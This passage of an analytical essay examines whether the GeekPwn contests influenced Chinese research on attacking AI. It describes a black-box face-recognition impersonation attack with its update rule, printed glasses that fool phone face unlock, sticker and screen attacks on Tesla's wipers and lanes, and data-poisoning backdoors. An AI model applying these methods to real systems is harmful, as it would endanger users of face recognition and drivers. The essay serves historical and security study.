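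Outsiders can't check for favouritism because the organisers conceal the makers' names. Withholding the names protects users until a flaw is fixed, and may protect the organisers from legal trouble, but it also hides how many attacks target sponsors' products and how many target other companies'. The organisers could publish those totals once the makers have fixed the flaws, without revealing technical details.

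The conflict of interest may grow. GEEKCON describes itself as non-profit, but a security company, DARKNAVY, runs it, and the organisers are now developing a security rating for smart devices. Wang has a good argument for one. He told Sixth Tone that an expert might need more than a year to hack a car from a company that invests steadily in security but only weeks to hack another, and that companies have little reason to invest if they see no return. A public rating would let buyers see the difference. But GEEKCON would then be grading products from its sponsors and their competitors.

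## What did the contests teach Chinese researchers about attacking AI?

Several people who competed at GeekPwn in 2018 later published attacks on AI systems. They might have done so anyway, since some of them were already experts when they arrived. GeekPwn could have influenced Chinese research in four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible effect | Evidence that would show it |
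|---|---|
| New techniques | A later paper credits a method to the contest, or uses one that first appeared there |
| Trained people | Researchers first attacked AI at the contest and continued afterwards |
| A habit of testing whole products | Researchers attacked only models before the contest and complete products after it |
| Publicity that moved companies | A company attributes a fix, a budget or a new policy to a demonstration |

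The best-documented cases come from Tsinghua University and Tencent.

### Tsinghua's record

Tsinghua's TSAIL team had published its momentum method and won all three tracks at NIPS 2017 before GeekPwn launched CAAD in May 2018. TSAIL beat 106 other teams in the NIPS defence track, according to Liao and colleagues. GeekPwn mentioned these wins in its press release on the 2018 results.

Dong Yinpeng, a member of the team, completed his doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (Dong, 2021), in December 2021. In it, he tests one of his methods on 1,000 images from the 2017 contest and on its three best defences, and he lists the three first places from that contest among his achievements. He doesn't list CAAD, and his acknowledgements don't mention any contest. Leaving out CAAD is only weak evidence that it influenced him less, because TSAIL came second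 or third in its online tracks and people tend to list their victories.

One technique may still have passed from CAAD to Tsinghua. The contest's overall winners, who beat TSAIL in the targeted track, smoothed the gradient with a Gaussian curve. The next year Dong and others from TSAIL published an attack that did the same. Dong's thesis doesn't credit the contest for the idea. Both teams were working on the same problem, so they may have found the same answer independently. Notes or code from before October 2018, when the winners published their method, could settle the question.

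Another Chinese team, Dong, Zhang and Yu from the University of Science and Technology of China, wrote a paper about their CAAD entries. They had trained the entries against ten published classifiers, giving two of them half weight. The contest gave them a reason to develop the method, but the basic idea of training a network to produce adversarial examples came from a 2017 paper by Baluja and Fischer.

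CAAD also gave later researchers a defence to test attacks against. Wang and colleagues chose the contest's winning defence as a target for their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo attack, and Dong's thesis cites the paper that describes that defence. But researchers at Facebook and Johns Hopkins University developed it.

### Dong's attack on face recognition

In 2019 Dong, Su and colleagues, including Dong's supervisor Zhu Jun and three researchers from Tencent AI Lab, published *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. The paper describes an attack that needs neither the model's weights nor its scores. The attacker submits a picture and learns only whether the system accepts it as the target person.

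Suppose x is a photograph of the attacker. The attack looks for a picture x* that is as close to x as possible but that the system still accepts as the target. It starts with a photograph of the target, which the system accepts, and gradually moves it towards x. Each trial picture is

x_new = x* + z + μ · (x − x*)

where z is random noise and the last term pulls the picture towards the attacker's photograph. If the system accepts x_new and x_new is closer to x, it becomes the new x*. Otherwise the attack discards it and tries again. By the end, a person sees the attacker's face while the system still accepts it as the target's.

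The pull is necessary because a 112-by-112-pixel picture has 37,632 values, and random noise in so many dimensions almost never points towards x. But the system rejects nearly every trial if μ is too large, and progress is slow if it is too small, so the program raises μ when more than one trial in five succeeds and lowers it when fewer do.

The program uses two shortcuts to save queries. It generates the noise on a coarser grid of 45 by 45 points, which has only 6,075 values, and enlarges it to fit the picture. It also changes only a twentieth of those values at a time, favouring the ones that changed most in earlier successful trials.

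The researchers tested impersonation on 500 pairs of faces. The table shows how much a typical pixel value had to change, on a scale of 0 to 255, to fool ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition model. Its figures are converted from the mean squared errors in the paper and the thesis, assuming pixel values there run from 0 to 1.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
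| Boundary attack | 36 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Optimisation attack | 32 | 15 | 2.2 |
| Dong and colleagues' attack | 12 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The new attack's advantage over the boundary attack nearly disappears after 100,000 queries. Results with fewer queries matter more in practice, because a company may charge for each query or notice that someone is submitting thousands of similar pictures.

The paper also reports an attack on a real face-verification service, which Dong's thesis identifies as Tencent's own. The service returned a similarity score, but the researchers used only whether it was above 90. They attacked ten pairs of faces with up to 10,000 queries each. By the same conversion, their pictures differed from the originals by about 13 steps per value, compared with about 33 for the two older attacks. Tencent's service was therefore much harder to fool than ArcFace, where the same number of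 queries had brought the change below two steps. The researchers uploaded image files, so they didn't have to get past a camera or a liveness check.

Only the dates and the people connect the paper on attacking commercial face recognition to GeekPwn. TSAIL failed to fool Amazon's celebrity recognition on stage in Shanghai in October 2018, and the paper appeared the following April, which suggests a possible link. But the method wouldn't have helped much on stage. The five losing teams made about 90 attempts between them, and fitting 10,000 queries into the 20 minutes that the winners needed would have meant more than eight a second. The paper's acknowledgements mention an internship at Tencent AI Lab but no contest, and the internship explains the choice of target at least as well as GeekPwn does.

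The same is true of RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reports that in January 2021 the company's researchers used printed glasses to get past the face recognition of 19 Android phones and about a dozen apps. They used a photograph of the target to compute a pattern for the area around the eyes, then printed it. GeekPwn had long encouraged tests like this on products anyone could buy. But Dong's paper cites earlier work that fooled face recognition with printed glasses, so the idea didn't have to come from the contest. RealAI is linked to GeekPwn through TSAIL's university, an even weaker link than Dong's own participation.

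### Blade and Keen Security Lab

Blade, a Tencent security team, entered both live contests in 2018 and received a special mention in Shanghai. The contests at least gave the team practice in producing adversarial examples under pressure, but GeekPwn's release doesn't describe Blade's method or connect its entry to any later work.

Five months after the Shanghai final, a different Tencent team, Keen Security Lab, published the company's better-known study, on the driver-assistance system in a Tesla Model S. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how the researchers took remote control of the steering and fooled the neural networks that operate the wipers and detect lanes.

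Tesla's automatic wipers use a camera and a network that estimates the probability that the windscreen is wet. The researchers first fed altered images directly into the car's computer. Changes that a person could hardly see raised the estimate from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers started. Each trial on the car took at least a second, which made attacks using a surrogate model or an estimated gradient too slow, so the researchers used a different search method.

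This didn't work outside the computer, because nobody can control every pixel that a car's camera records. The researchers instead showed patterns on a screen in front of the car and used the network's responses to improve them until the wipers came on.

The lab found it harder to hide a real lane from the car than to make it detect a false one. Patches on a real road made the system lose a lane marking, but they were so conspicuous that a driver would probably have noticed them, and the lab concluded that the lane detector was robust against this attack. A few small stickers were enough to create a false lane that led the car towards the oncoming lane. The lab blamed the car's design as well as its neural network, because the car followed the false lane without detecting that it led into oncoming traffic. A contest that scores only the labels of photographs would miss this kind of failure.

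The paper's eleven references don't include a contest. One of the attacks the lab tried came from a 2017 paper co-written by Yash Sharma, who later won CAAD. The lab found the flaws in 2017 and 2018, according to The Register (2019), and the car's software was version 2018.6.1, so the work probably began before CAAD did. GeekPwn's earlier activities could still have had some influence, but here too the only evidence is dates and people. GeekPwn had invited attacks on self-driving systems in 2017, and many of the lab's researchers had come from KEEN, which ran the contest.

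Publicity brought attention to the AI attacks, but Tesla publicly committed to fixing only the ordinary software flaws. After Tencent Keen Security Lab took over a Model S through such flaws in 2016, Tesla issued an update within ten days and added a check on the origin of software, according to the lab. In 2019 Tesla again said it had fixed the main software vulnerability, but it did not announce a fix for the wipers or the lane detector. In replies published by the lab, the company said that drivers would not face a television in front of the windscreen in real life, and that they could override Autopilot at any time. Elon Musk nevertheless praised the findings, NDTV reported.

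### The case for influence

In a TechNode interview that GeekPwn paid for, Wang Qi says that GeekPwn is a small stage that aims to make security researchers better, and that they are getting better. He gives no examples or figures to support this. He also has an obvious interest in the claim, so the interview is better evidence of what he wanted the contest to do than of what it achieved.

Wang argues that AI developers should learn to think like attackers, because hackers discover vulnerabilities but don't create them. He blames vulnerabilities on human error and on companies that put speed and convenience before security, just as nobody designing a car starts with the airbag. He expects to reduce the number of vulnerabilities and make attacks more expensive, but not to eliminate vulnerabilities entirely.

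Human error is a better explanation for the face-recognition door that a contestant opened in 2017 than for adversarial examples, which can fool a model even if nobody made a programming mistake. But his point about priorities applies to both. Companies usually train a model to be accurate on ordinary pictures, and making it resist attacks takes more computing power and somewhat reduces that accuracy.

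The contest's list of participants is better evidence of its influence than Wang's interview. The 2018 final in Shanghai brought together machine-learning researchers from Tsinghua, a Tencent security team, and a team from Alibaba and the University of Science and Technology of China. Three years later, Alibaba and Tsinghua were running their own contests. Dong and Pang Tianyu, both former contestants, co-wrote the report by Chen and colleagues on one of those contests.

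GeekPwn could have prepared Dong and Pang to run a contest and teach others, but so could the NIPS 2017 contest. They had also competed there, and they helped write the organisers' report on it with Kurakin and colleagues.

The evidence that publicity influenced companies is mostly Wang's story about the security chief who volunteered his company's devices for the contest. The story shows that one insider expected a public hack to help. Wang told Sixth Tone that the company still spends far less on security than on its main business, cameras and image processing, and he doesn't say whether a hack ever changed its spending. Sixth Tone also reports that the idea of employing hackers had been spreading among Chinese companies since 2010, four years before the first GeekPwn.

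### The case against

Sharma and colleagues point out that CAAD copied the NIPS 2017 contest so closely that contestants could build on the earlier solutions. GeekPwn added prize money, publicity and live events, but Google's researchers had already set the scientific problem, and TSAIL had already won the NIPS contest.

Many of the best teams in 2018, including the winners of all three online tracks and of the live contest in Shanghai, consisted of machine-learning researchers working abroad. The defence winners, Xie and colleagues, could hardly have learned adversarial training from GeekPwn in the few months between CAAD's launch and its results.

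Chinese teams can learn from foreign teams that beat them, which weakens this objection. They may have learned the smoothing method this way, but the foreign winners also published their papers and code, so Chinese researchers could have learned it without entering the contest.

The contest was also small. GeekPwn says that nearly a hundred teams entered CAAD online, while Sixth Tone puts the number of white-hat hackers in China at more than 170,000 in 2021. Even if every team had five Chinese members, only about 500 people would have taken part, or 0.3 per cent of China's white-hat hackers. GeekPwn could have influenced the rest only through publications, teaching or news coverage.

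These objections mainly concern CAAD. GeekPwn had invited Goodfellow to speak in 2016 and accepted attacks on AI products in 2017, before it copied the academic contest. It also gave contestants locks and speakers to attack, which NIPS did not. If the organisers taught machine-learning researchers anything distinctive, it was probably to test the whole product.

Tsinghua's work moved from attacking published classifiers in 2017 to attacking a commercial service in 2019 and, through RealAI, phones in 2021. The contests may not have caused this shift. Dong's internship at Tencent could explain the move to a commercial service, and the spread of face recognition in Chinese phones and payment systems gave researchers a reason to study it anyway.

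Security researchers didn't need the contests to teach them to attack whole products. Keen Security Lab was hacking complete cars in 2016. Chen, Ma and Ma, of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, had studied how to hack liveness detection, a part of the product outside the recognition model, months before their lab demonstrated its fingerprint attack at GeekPwn. KEEN's founders had attacked finished products at Pwn2Own before they started GeekPwn, so they probably brought the habit with them.

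### What CAAD rewarded and what it left out

CAAD limited how much each pixel value could change and gave contestants exact control over the image file. Outside a contest, an attacker rarely has that control and may not need to keep the changes small. RealAI's testers, for example, could wear conspicuous glasses as long as nobody was watching. The pixel limit mainly made the contest easier to score and prepare for.

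CAAD also prevented contestants from querying the models they attacked. Real services respond to queries, and Dong's attack on Tencent's service depended on those responses. Contestants therefore got more practice in transferring attacks from other models than in learning from a target's responses.

Real face-recognition systems have protections that CAAD's classifiers lacked. Attacks that work well against a face recogniser alone become less practical once the system also checks for fakes, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025). In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) use a projector to try to get past liveness detection, which they say earlier physical attacks frequently failed. Many attacks have been published, but it is still difficult to judge how dangerous each one is in practice, as Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point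 out in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*. Several of Cao and Zhu's team work at the Chinese company Ping An Technology.

In a lecture on AI security, *专题2 人工智能及其安全*, Ji Xiaoyu of Zhejiang University teaches adversarial examples alongside two attacks that don't involve altering the input, data poisoning and model theft. Data poisoning means tampering with the examples from which a model learns. An attacker might add photographs of many people wearing the same unusual glasses to a face recogniser's training data and label them all as one employee. The model could work normally in tests but later let in anyone who wore those glasses. CAAD's attackers could not try this because they had no access to the defenders' training data.

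Model theft means copying a model without access to its weights. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records the outputs and trains another model to reproduce them. The copy might save the attacker from paying for the original, and it can also stand in for the original when the attacker builds adversarial examples. CAAD's ban on queries also ruled out model theft.

Chinese researchers studied some of these problems anyway. In 2021 Dong and colleagues published a method for finding backdoors (hidden triggers like the glasses in the example) in models whose weights the tester cannot see.
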